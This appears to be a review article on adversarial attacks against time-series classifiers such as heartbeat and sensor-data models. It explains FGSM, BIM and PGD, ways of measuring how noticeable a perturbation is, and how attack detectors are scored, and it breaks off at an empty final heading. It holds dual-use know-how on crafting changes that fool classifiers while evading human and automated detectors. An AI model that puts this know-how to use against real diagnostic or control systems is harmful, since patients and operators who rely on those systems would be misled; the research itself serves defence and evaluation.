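# Evaluating adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers under human and automated detection

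## How time-series classifiers are attacked and where a change could be noticed

A time-series classifier is a model that assigns a class to an ordered sequence of measurements. For example, it may label the recording of one heartbeat "normal" or "heart attack". An adversarial attack changes the recording slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually judge such attacks by the number of errors they cause. But a person who reads the plot can notice that a changed curve looks odd, and an automated test can block the recording before it reaches the classifier. An attack that fools the classifier every time may therefore still fail in practice, so a full evaluation has to measure both how many errors the attack causes and how easily people and automated tests can detect it.

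### Heartbeats and the UCR archive

ECG200 is a convenient example because it has only 200 recordings of the heart's electrical activity, each covering a single heartbeat as a row of 96 numbers. According to RDocumentation's *ecg200*, 133 of them are normal heartbeats and 67 show a myocardial infarction (heart attack). The exact time between one number and the next seems to be unknown. A list of datasets in *TimePoint* (2025) confirms that half of the recordings are for training and half for testing. A classifier learns from the 100 training recordings, then takes the 96 numbers of an unfamiliar heartbeat and returns a probability for each class. A classifier that always answered "normal" would be right about two-thirds of the time, so an accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it may sound.

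The dataset belongs to the UCR archive, a public collection named after the University of California, Riverside, which most research into these attacks uses. The archive grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018). Its contents include outlines of leaves, engine noise, household electricity use, and light spectra of beef and coffee. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, so one research group can reproduce another's results exactly.

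The curators also rescaled the older series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, whatever the original unit. For the datasets added in 2018, they supply raw values where they can, and experimenters have to rescale these for 0.1 to mean the same thing.

The archive's data is tidier than real-world data. Its series are mostly aligned and cut to equal length, and every one belongs to a class, with no option for "none of these". Some test sets are tiny. Dau and colleagues also warn against reporting results on a hand-picked subset, which they illustrate with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat the standard baseline on all 20 datasets they chose to show, but on the full 85 it won by at least one percentage point on only 19. Studies of attacks often use a handful of datasets, so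 the warning applies to them as well.

### How the attacks work

An adversarial perturbation is a change added to an input to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Here x is the original series and x′ is the changed one. Most studies limit the change with epsilon (ε), the largest amount by which any single point may move up or down. Other measures of the distance between x and x′ are less common.

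Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can calculate how changing each point of the input would affect the output. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and relies on the classifier's outputs or on a substitute model that behaves similarly.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses the loss J, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the right class y shrinks. The gradient of the loss, ∇J, gives for each point the direction in which a small move would increase J. FGSM keeps only the direction and moves every point by the full ε in one step:

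x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

A toy series of five points with one spike makes this concrete: x = (−0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5, −0.5). Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, as in the archive. Let the classifier multiply the points by the weights (2, −1, 1, −1, 3) and add up the products, with a positive total meaning "normal" and a negative total "infarction". The total is 0.5, so the answer is "normal", and suppose that this is correct. The loss grows as the total falls. FGSM therefore lowers the points with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. With ε = 0.1 the result is

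x′ = (−0.6, −0.4, 1.9, −0.4, −0.6),

and the total is now −0.3. The answer has become "infarction".

No point moved by more than 0.1, yet the total fell by 0.8 because all five shifts lowered it. Shifts of 0.1 with random signs would mostly cancel out and would change this answer only one time in eight.

The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are closely related attacks that replace the single large step with many small ones of size α. They recalculate the gradient each time:

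x(t+1) = Clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) ]

"Clip" moves any point that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Some papers use the two names interchangeably, and others write iFGSM for the iterated form. Iterating helps because a neural network, unlike the toy classifier, does not respond to changes in fixed proportions, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway through.

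### Counting wrong answers

The attack success rate is the share of all attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not anyone notices the change. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) uses this definition. Because classifiers also make mistakes on clean inputs, the rate can include errors that the attack didn't cause.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of ECG200's 100 test series correctly. An attack then makes it mislabel 45 of those 90, and the 10 earlier errors stay wrong. The attack success rate is 55% over all inputs and 50% over the initially correct ones. The two figures are close because the classifier is good. A poorer classifier might label 60 series correctly, and the attack might make it mislabel 15 of them. The rate over all inputs is again 55%, but the rate over the initially correct ones is only 25%. Even with no attack,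 the first measure would give this poorer classifier an attack success rate of 40%.

If a is the accuracy on clean inputs and s the attack's success rate among the inputs initially classified correctly, the share of all inputs misclassified after the attack is 1 − a(1 − s), provided that earlier errors stay errors. This condition can fail because an attack that pushes the classifier away from its current answer can turn a mistake into a correct answer. With only two classes, every changed mistake becomes a correct answer. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) uses a "fooling rate", the share of all inputs for which the predicted class changes, which counts these accidental corrections as successes. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator and the clean accuracy.

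### How vulnerable the classifiers are

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues began the work on attacking neural-network time-series classifiers with *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019). They knew of only one earlier attack on time-series classification, in which Oregi and colleagues (2018) fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on one simulated dataset. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers, on each of the 85 datasets then in the archive. They attacked the test series with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1.

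Accuracy fell on average by 43.2% under FGSM and by 56.89% under BIM. It is unclear whether these are relative losses or percentage points, but the results for single datasets suggest points. The Beef dataset has 30 test series, and its losses of 56.7% and 66.7% correspond exactly to 17 and 20 of them. The attacks were ineffective only on DiatomSizeReduction, where the network's accuracy was just 30% before the attacks. On Ham, which contains spectra of Spanish and French cured hams, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%.

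Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with 24 points per series, was the second most resistant dataset. In one series that the researchers plotted from it, FGSM changed the predicted class only once ε reached 0.3. The toy example suggests that this is because small changes add up to less when there are fewer points.

The changed series also reduced the accuracy of a network they were not designed for. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues gave them to a second, fully convolutional network, its accuracy dropped by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) describes another black-box attack, which uses a substitute model that imitates the target. The target classifiers, one of which was not a neural network, were susceptible on all 42 datasets tested.

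Newer architectures are still vulnerable. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) tested InceptionTime, a more recent convolutional network, on the 2018 archive with the same limit of 0.1. Average accuracy fell from 0.823 to 0.486 under FGSM and 0.437 under PGD. The attack success rates were therefore about 51% and 56% over all inputs, or very roughly 41% and 47% over the initially correct ones. These losses are smaller than those of 2019, but the network, datasets and attack settings also differ, so this is not good evidence of progress. Han's best defence, which averages six separately trained models, raised accuracy under PGD to 0.559, still far below the 0.823 without an attack.

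Baronov and colleagues allowed changes three to four times as large, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4, on three two-class datasets and three kinds of network. Their fooling rates run from 6% to 88% for FGSM and from 11% to 99% for its iterated form. Part of this spread comes from the choice of attack rather than the robustness of the network. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, FGSM changed the convolutional network's prediction for 6.4% of inputs, while the iterated attack changed it for 98.9%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made that network look robust. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap on a dataset of engine noise, where FGSM stopped working at larger values of ε while BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero.

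Pretrained models learn general features from large collections of recordings before a user adapts them to a particular task. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked classifiers adapted from such models for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp. They had no access to the adapted classifiers and instead used the published pretrained part and a small set of labelled examples. At ε = 0.1, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points across 36 combinations of task, model and test procedure.

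The loss was 31.8 points where users had adapted the model by training only a simple final layer, and 14.0 points where they had retrained the whole network. One fully retrained seizure detector fell from 85.5% to 63.4%. Cong and colleagues also tried random noise for comparison. It changed balanced accuracy by less than one point in 32 of 40 combinations, so sensitivity to disturbance alone does not explain the damage.

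There is little evidence on how well pretrained classifiers that handle any kind of series withstand attacks. *Mantis* (2025) introduced one that did better on average than nine alternatives across 27 multi-channel datasets, but no adversarial test of it or its close relatives seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six pretrained forecasting models and found that all of them were vulnerable and that small input changes could reverse a predicted trend. Applying these results to classifiers would be a guess, because classifiers assign labels rather than predict future values.

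### From sensor to decision

All of these experiments begin with a finished file of numbers. In use, a signal passes through several stages before anyone acts on it. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes one such chain. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, which works only if each crystal sits at the right angle. While a crystal rotates, two sensors record beam losses. Software cuts the recording into overlapping windows, rescales each one to mean zero and standard deviation one, and pads it with zeros to a fixed length. A convolutional network then estimates the probability that each window shows correct alignment. A human operator reads the curve of these probabilities and picks the region in which to fine-tune the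 angle.

The network's accuracy on unattacked data was 0.939. Fink and colleagues modelled plausible sensor noise as one disturbance shared by both channels plus a smaller, separate one for each. When the shared disturbance was limited to 0.10 standard deviations, their attack left 79.4% of the predictions unchanged. With a limit of 0.20, it left 39.2% unchanged.

The stage at which the attack enters matters a great deal. When the researchers let an attack alter the rescaled and padded numbers directly, only 9.5% of predictions appeared to hold, but when they ran the same altered inputs through the real chain, 76.7% held. The five-point example has the same flaw. After the attack, its mean is −0.02 and its standard deviation is 0.96, values that no recording could produce in a system that rescales every series. Rescaling it properly moves the total from −0.3 to −0.23, so this attack still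 works, but many of the CERN attacks did not. Whether an attacker could reach the signal at any stage is a separate question.

A change could be noticed at two points in such a chain. One is just before the classifier, where a detector can examine the input. A detector is any automated test that labels an input as attacked or clean before anyone relies on its predicted class. It can be as simple as a check of the mean or as complex as a second neural network. Fink and colleagues describe no detector in the CERN chain, but they remark that changes in the padded region, where every value should be exactly zero, would be easy to flag.

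A person looking at the plotted signal could also notice a change, as when a cardiologist reads the heartbeat alongside the classifier's output. This check depends on what the person has on the screen. The operator at CERN identifies the alignment region from the classifier's output, and a curve of probabilities can look orderly even when it is wrong. In one trial, Fink and colleagues altered a short stretch of a recorded scan. The network's outputs in the targeted windows shifted smoothly from correct alignment to a similar but undesirable state, while the rest of the trace looked unchanged.

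Neither the person nor the detector normally has the original recording for comparison. The person has to judge from experience whether the series looks genuine, and the detector has to compare it with the statistics of clean data.

### Why a line plot may give more away than an image

The idea of an adversarial perturbation that nobody notices comes from research on images and may not carry over to curves. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two examples. An attack that changes one pixel of a photograph by 37.72% is hard to spot, but a similar attack that changes one of the 96 values in an ECG200 heartbeat by the same percentage leaves an obvious kink in the plotted curve.

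A single changed value is easier to notice in a time series than in a photograph, partly because it is a larger share of the data. A photograph at 224 by 224, the usual size for the network in the example, has about 50,000 pixels, while the heartbeat has only 96 values, so each value is about a hundredth of it. The way the data are displayed also matters. An image shows a value as one shade among thousands, many of them already irregular, while a line plot shows it as a height joined to its neighbours. Displacing one value therefore also bends the line on either side, which stands out against an otherwise fairly smooth curve.

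Wang and colleagues call their comparison "just a toy case", and one photograph and one heartbeat cannot establish a general rule. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) provides a counterexample. Its plots of a clean series and the FGSM and PGD versions overlap so closely that they are hard to tell apart by eye, even with the original there for comparison.

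The two findings are compatible because the changes differ in size and shape. On a plot ten centimetres high that spans four standard deviations, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 millimetres. If every point shifts by that much, the change may look like ordinary noise in a rough recording, or it may make a smooth curve look jagged. Baronov and colleagues set limits of 0.3 to 0.4, which is 7.5 to 10 millimetres on the same plot, and they report that FGSM and its iterated form often left visible high-frequency artefacts.

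## Measuring the size and shape of a change

Few studies of these attacks test whether people notice the change. Most instead report a distance between the original series x and the changed series x′, and assume that a smaller distance makes the change harder to notice. But different distance measures often rank attacks differently, so the choice of measure can determine which attack looks stealthiest. In the formulas below, r = x′ − x is the change, rᵢ is its value at point i, and n is the number of points.

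### Comparing point by point

The two most common distances are

L2 = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

L∞ = the largest |rᵢ|

In FGSM, BIM and PGD, ε limits L∞, which is the same whether one point moves by 0.1 or 96 points do. L2 grows with the number of points moved, so an attack that changes every point has a larger L2 on a longer series. If FGSM moves every point by 0.1, L2 is 0.1√n for a series of n points, which is 0.98 for a 96-point heartbeat in ECG200 and 0.49 for a 24-point series in ItalyPowerDemand.

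A third measure, sometimes called L0, is the number of points where rᵢ is not zero. Wang and colleagues knew of no other measure designed for noticeability in time series, but they thought this one was insufficient. It ignores the size of the change. FGSM usually changes every point, so it gets the worst possible score however small ε is, while an attack that puts an obvious kink in a heartbeat by changing a single point scores 1.

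Some papers divide the size of the change by the size of the series. The perturbation ratio is

ρ = ‖r‖ / ‖x‖

where ‖·‖ is a norm such as L2. For a series with mean zero and standard deviation one, ‖x‖ is √n, so FGSM's ratio is simply ε. On raw data the ratio can mislead. If a patient's temperature varies by one degree around 37 °C, a shift of half a degree is half the variation, but ρ is only about 1.4%.

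Wang and colleagues therefore propose a domain perturbation ratio, which replaces the denominator with the range of values in the test set:

ρ* = ‖r‖ / Σᵢ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest values of any test series at point i. The published figures are consistent with a numerator that sums absolute changes, which makes ρ* the average change divided by the average range. With the same step of 0.3, FGSM's ratio was 8% on a set of simulated curves, 14% on ECG200 and 72% on one set of finger-bone outlines, presumably because those outlines differ little from one another. A few series with extreme values in the test set can widen the range and make every attack look smaller.

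None of these measures depends on the order of the points. Shuffling x and x′ in the same way leaves every score unchanged, although it would turn a smooth bump into scattered spikes. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) object to such distances because they compare individual values, while people look at the curve's overall shape.

### Allowing for shifts in time

L2 can give a larger value for moving a peak slightly than for deleting it. Suppose an attack moves a peak one step earlier, from 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The change is 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, so L2 is √2, or about 1.41. Deleting the peak would give an L2 of 1.

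Dynamic time warping avoids this by stretching the two series in time before comparing them. It fills in a grid of costs,

C(i, j) = |xᵢ − x′ⱼ| + min[C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)]

and the last cell, C(n, n), is the warping distance. The three terms in the minimum correspond to moving ahead in one series, in the other, or in both. In the example, the first two zeros of the original match the first zero of the changed series, the peaks match each other, and the remaining zeros match zeros. The warping distance is 0.

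Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue for limiting attacks by warping distance instead of L2. Their concern is that an attack within an L2 limit may turn a series into one that really belongs to another class, which would make the classifier's new answer correct. In WISDM, a dataset of human movement, they found series from different classes no more than 2 apart in L2, while FGSM and PGD needed a limit of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. A limit loose enough for the attacks to work therefore also admitted real series from other classes, so it couldn't guarantee that an attacked series kept its class. The attacks may still not have changed the class, because most changes of that size may not bring a series close to another class.

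Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that, for the same bound δ, the warping limit admits everything that the L2 limit admits and more:

{x′ : DTW(x, x′) ≤ δ} ⊃ {x′ : ‖x − x′‖² ≤ δ}

One permitted alignment matches each point with its counterpart at the same time step. If the grid uses squared differences, this alignment's total is exactly the squared L2 distance, so the smallest total over all permitted alignments can't be larger.

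The theorem shows that the warping limit allows an attack more series than the L2 limit does, but not that the extra series still belong to the original class. Any series of the wrong class that fits within the L2 limit also fits within the warping limit. A tighter warping limit might exclude such series, but the evidence is a plot of one dataset, in which the classes form clearer clusters under warping distance than under L2.

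The warping distance can also be small when the shape has changed a lot. The distance between 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 is 0, although the spike has become a plateau. Belkhouja and colleagues found that when an alignment matched a few points with very many, the attack produced a series that didn't resemble the original, so they excluded such alignments. In some applications, timing determines the class. Chen and colleagues report that cardiologists labelled heart rhythms by the intervals between peaks, and stretching an interval can add little or nothing to the warping distance.

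The Wasserstein distance is a compromise, because it charges for how far a peak has moved. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, calculates it from running totals:

W = Σᵢ |(x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (x′₁ + … + x′ᵢ)|

The earth mover's distance is usually pictured as moving earth, with the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. The distance is 1 when the peak moves by one step and 3 when it moves by three steps in a longer series. In both cases, the L2 distance is 1.41 and the warping distance is 0.

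The earth-moving analogy requires equal amounts of earth in both series and no negative amounts. As Wessell acknowledges, the distance is strictly undefined when the totals differ, and rescaled heartbeats also contain negative values. The formula still returns a number, but upward and downward changes cancel in the running totals, so rapid jitter adds very little to the distance.

### Roughness and frequency

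Two changes can be equally large and still look different. If one attack adds 0.2 to every point of a five-point series and another alternately adds and subtracts 0.2, both changes have an L2 norm of √(5 × 0.04) ≈ 0.447 and an L∞ norm of 0.2. The first moves the curve up without altering its shape, while the second adds a sawtooth.

Roughness separates them by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring values of the change:

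R = (r₂ − r₁)² + (r₃ − r₂)² + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁)²

The constant shift has a roughness of 0. The alternating change jumps by 0.4 four times, so its roughness is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64.

Chen and colleagues use the variance of these differences instead of the sum of their squares, which gives 0 and 0.16. They take a score of zero to mean that the curve has kept its shape, but a steady upward drift also scores zero because all its steps are equal. They chose roughness partly for speed. Their heart recordings typically contain about 9,000 values, so a warping grid has about 81 million cells. Each step of their attack took 12.28 seconds with a version of warping distance and 0.05 seconds with roughness.

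Roughness does not measure the size of a constant shift, so raising the curve by 10 scores the same as raising it by 0.2. Such a shift would be useless as an attack on a system that rescales every series to mean zero, because the rescaling would remove it before it reached the classifier. Roughness also does not account for how noisy the original series is.

Frequency analysis describes the change as a sum of waves. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, use the discrete cosine transform:

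wₖ = dₖ Σᵢ rᵢ cos(π(2i − 1)k / 2n)

The sum runs from i = 1 to n, and dₖ is a scaling constant. A larger k means a faster wave. Their low-frequency score is the L2 size of the slow part, which they define as the lowest quarter of the frequencies. The score doesn't show where in the series the change occurs, and the cutoff is a matter of choice.

The table gives every measure for the three examples. For the last two, the original is a flat line at zero, and the low-frequency scores use a scaling that preserves L2.

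| Measure | Peak moved one step | Constant shift of 0.2 | Alternating ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Changed points | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Warping distance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein formula | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Roughness | 6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Low-frequency score | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The constant shift does better on roughness, while the sawtooth does better on the Wasserstein formula and the low-frequency score. These results differ because the measures reflect opposite theories of what people notice. Chen and colleagues treat smooth changes as less noticeable, whereas Gu and colleagues argue that slow changes, such as a shift in level, stand out more than fast oscillation, and their attack removes the slow part.

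Gu and colleagues didn't test this on people. Their main example of a conspicuous slow change is a square wave, whose abrupt edges also contain high frequencies, so the edges may be what makes it conspicuous. Each theory could also hold for a different kind of data, with jitter being hard to notice in a noisy recording and drift in a smooth one.

The experiments do show that an attack's frequency content can change with almost no effect on its success rate. On heartbeats, the full attack succeeded on 82.60% of series and had a low-frequency score of 2.41. Without the step that removes slow waves, it succeeded on 82.46% and the score rose to 5.39. L2 rose much less, from 13.25 to 14.67. These L2 values are hard to reconcile with the stated limit of 0.25. If that limit applies to each point, as it does for FGSM, an L2 of 13 would require about 2,700 points, far more than a single heartbeat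 in the archive has. The L2 values are probably on another scale and useful only for comparison with each other.

### When the attack minimises the measure

An attack can be designed to keep any of these distances small, and it tends to do well on the distance it was designed for. Wessell tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that searches for a small change that causes an error. He ran it with several definitions of "small" and compared the results at similar success rates, between 89% and 95%. The table shows three versions of the attack against a convolutional network on ECG200. The Fréchet distance is roughly the largest gap between two curves after the best alignment in time. The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

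| Distance the attack minimised | L2 | Warping | Wasserstein | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.012 | 4.41 | 0.039 | 0.214 |
| L∞ | 0.029 | 10.29 | 0.079 | 0.203 |
| Wasserstein | 0.079 | 12.39 | 0.006 | 0.566 |

The Wasserstein version has by far the smallest Wasserstein distance and the largest value in every other column. Its L2 score is more than six times that of the L2 version. A paper that reported only the distance its own attack minimised could present any of the three versions as the least noticeable. The differences in how often each version fooled Wessell's readers were not statistically significant, so they don't show which is least noticeable either.

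### Distance from a class

All the measures so far compare the changed series with its own original, which a person or detector normally doesn't have. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that compares it with whole classes. Their Camouflage Coefficient is

CC = (‖x′ − mₐ‖ / dₐ) / (‖x′ − m_b‖ / d_b)

where a is the original class and b is the class that the classifier now predicts. The class centre m is the point-by-point average of the test series in that class, and d is their average distance from it. Dividing by d allows for the fact that some classes are more spread out than others.

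Suppose a changed series is 3 units from the centre of its original class and 4 units from the centre of its predicted class, and members of both classes are typically 2 units from their own class's centre. The coefficient is (3/2) / (4/2) = 0.75, so the series still fits its original class better. If members of the original class were typically 1 unit from their centre, the coefficient would be 1.5.

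A value above 1 suggests that the changed series now resembles the predicted class more than its original class. The classifier may then not be wrong, since a person who saw only the changed series might choose the same label. Wang and colleagues regard such an attack as a partial failure, even though it counts toward the attack success rate.

They used the coefficient to evaluate TSFool, their own attack, which takes the position of the classes into account. They attacked recurrent neural networks, which read a series one step at a time. The networks were trained on ten UCR datasets, six of which consist of finger-bone outlines, so the averages cover less variety than ten unrelated datasets would. The table shows seven of the ten attacks they compared. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only the classifier's answers, and the transfer attack reuses series designed to fool a different network.

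| Attack | Attack success rate | Domain perturbation ratio | Camouflage Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 37.13% | 1.08 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.99 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.94 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.01% | 3.04% | 0.88 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 3.86% | 0.89 |
| Transfer attack | 19.54% | 7.68% | 1.20 |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.81 |

FGSM looks poor on both measures, with large changes and an average coefficient above 1. Carlini–Wagner makes changes about a seventh as large, but its average coefficient is only 0.14 lower. The size of a change is therefore a weak guide to whether the series still fits its class.

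TSFool's lead in the table comes partly from how it selects series. On ECG200, three of the rival attacks succeeded on exactly 74% of series, which was also the network's accuracy before any attack. The dataset has two classes, so an attack that reverses every prediction makes the network wrong on exactly the series it had classified correctly. TSFool picks series that the network initially classifies correctly, so this ceiling doesn't apply to it, and it scored 94.29%. When Wang and colleagues gave the other attacks the same selected series, the best of them averaged 84.29% over the ten datasets, only about 3.5 points behind TSFool.

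The coefficients also depend on how they are averaged. The published figures leave out the highest and lowest dataset for each attack. With all ten datasets included, TSFool averages 0.875 and Boundary Attack 0.865, which reverses their order. A second version of TSFool, which attacks every test series, does better at 0.78. However, its average perturbation ratio is 10.71%, compared with about 3.3% for Boundary Attack over the same ten datasets.

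A more basic weakness is that the centre may represent a varied class badly. For example, a class might contain two kinds of series in equal numbers, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Its centre is 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, which has two half-height peaks and looks like no member of the class. Every real member is 0.71 from this centre, so its relative distance is 1. An attack that produced the two-peaked curve would have a relative distance of 0 and therefore a perfect coefficient of 0, so an obviously odd series would score as better hidden than any genuine one.

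This problem is likely in practice because Wang and colleagues use L2 to measure distance from the centre. Under L2, a peak that shifts in time counts as a large change. Averaging has the same weakness, because it turns similar peaks at different times into a low, smeared bump.

Results for single datasets also raise doubts about the coefficient. On one set of bone outlines, TSFool's average coefficient was 1.13 although its perturbation ratio was only 2.40%, and on another the figures were 1.60 and 4.93%. Many of the original series were probably already relatively close to the centre of the wrong class, since such small changes are unlikely to have moved most series from one class to the other. Researchers would need to report each series' coefficient before the attack as well to separate the effect of the attack from the starting position. A low coefficient also does not guarantee that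 people will match an attacked series to the right class. On ECG200, where TSFool averaged 0.63, most volunteers matched two of seven attacked heartbeats to the wrong class.

Comparing the changed series with the nearest real member of each class would avoid relying on an average that is not itself a real series. The two-peaked curve would then be 0.71 from its nearest neighbour instead of 0 from an average. But a single mislabelled or unusual series could distort this measure, and the result would still depend on the choice of distance, such as L2 or warping distance.

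## Scoring detection by people and by machines

Distances measure how much an attack changes a series. To find out whether the change can be detected, researchers have to show attacked and clean series to a person, or run them through a detector, and count the right and wrong answers. The same scores work for both, because a volunteer's answer of "altered" is equivalent to a detector's flag.

### Four counts and the scores they give

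Suppose a test contains 100 attacked series and 100 clean ones, and a detector flags 90 of the attacked series and 10 of the clean ones. Every series falls into one of four cells: attacked and flagged (90), attacked and not flagged (10), clean and flagged (10), or clean and not flagged (90).

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
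| Clean | 10 false positives (FP) | 90 true negatives (TN) |

The usual scores are ratios of these counts.

| Score | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall, hit rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.9 |
| False-positive rate (false-alarm rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all series | 0.9 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.9 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.9 |

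F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table.

The true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags every series catches every attack. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on SVM-Based GPS Spoofing Detection Systems* plots how often a detector of fake GPS signals raises an alarm at each attack strength. The graphs leave out the settings with no attack, where false alarms would have appeared. The paper's reason is that the rate must be zero when there is nothing to detect, but a detector can still flag a clean signal. *ReLATE+* (2025), a study of attacks on time-series classifiers, reports results on clean data separately. One of its two tests, based on the Fourier transform, flagged clean data at a high rate.

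A detector's accuracy depends on the proportion of attacked series in the test. If half the series are attacked, a detector that flags at random scores 50%. If only 1% are attacked, a detector that never flags anything scores 99%. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) relies on a balanced test when it uses accuracy to judge its discriminators, which are neural networks trained to tell attacked series from clean ones.

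F1 does not depend on the number of true negatives and has no fixed chance level. On a balanced test, guessing by coin toss gives an F1 of about 0.5 and flagging every series gives 0.67, although neither method distinguishes attacked series from clean ones. If only a tenth of the series are attacked, flagging every series gives 0.18. *INTARG* (2026) reports F1 for streams of electricity data in which the attack alters only a chosen share of the readings, so its scores are not comparable with those from a balanced test.

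Sokerin and colleagues also use F1 to measure how well an attack is hidden, defining "concealability" as 1 − F1. On a balanced test set, concealability is 0.33 against a detector that flags everything, about 0.5 against one that flags at random half the time, and 1 against one that never flags. None of these detectors responds to the attack, so their scores differ only because they flag at different rates. A high concealability may therefore mean that the attack is well hidden or just that the detector rarely flags anything.

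### Moving the threshold

Most detectors calculate a score for each series and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean series. Suppose four attacked series score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
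| 0.55 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that random flagging can reach any point on the straight line between those corners, so a useful detector has to lie above that line.

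The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked series scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the attacked series scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy and F1, the AUC requires no choice of threshold and does not depend on how common attacks are.

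The weakness of AUC is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose one detector scores half of the attacked series above every clean series and cannot tell the other half from clean ones. A second detector scores half of the clean series below every attacked series and cannot tell the other half from attacked ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a threshold where 1% of clean series raise a false alarm, the first detector catches about half of the attacks and the second catches 2%.

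*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case much like the second detector, from a study of methods for guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple method was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. But of the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be training data, only 48% were, while its most confident "not in the training data" answers were all correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was 0%.

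The same gap appears in work on time series. *BadTime* (2025) tests whether anomaly detectors notice a hidden trigger in the input of a forecasting model. In one case the AUC was 0.632, which looks better than chance, but at a false-positive rate of 5% the detector flagged no more triggered windows than clean ones. Even a detector with an excellent AUC can raise many false alarms when its threshold is set to catch most attacks. *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection* reports an AUC of 0.97 for one version of a detector of FGSM attacks on images. At the threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, that version also flagged 13.4% of clean images.

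Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low end. This seems the right default for detectors too, but it needs far more clean data than many time-series datasets contain. ECG200 has 100 test series, so one false alarm means a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on all 100, its actual rate could plausibly be almost 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean series without a false alarm. The threshold should also come from separate clean data, because choosing it on the test series makes the result look better than it is.

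### When attacks are rare

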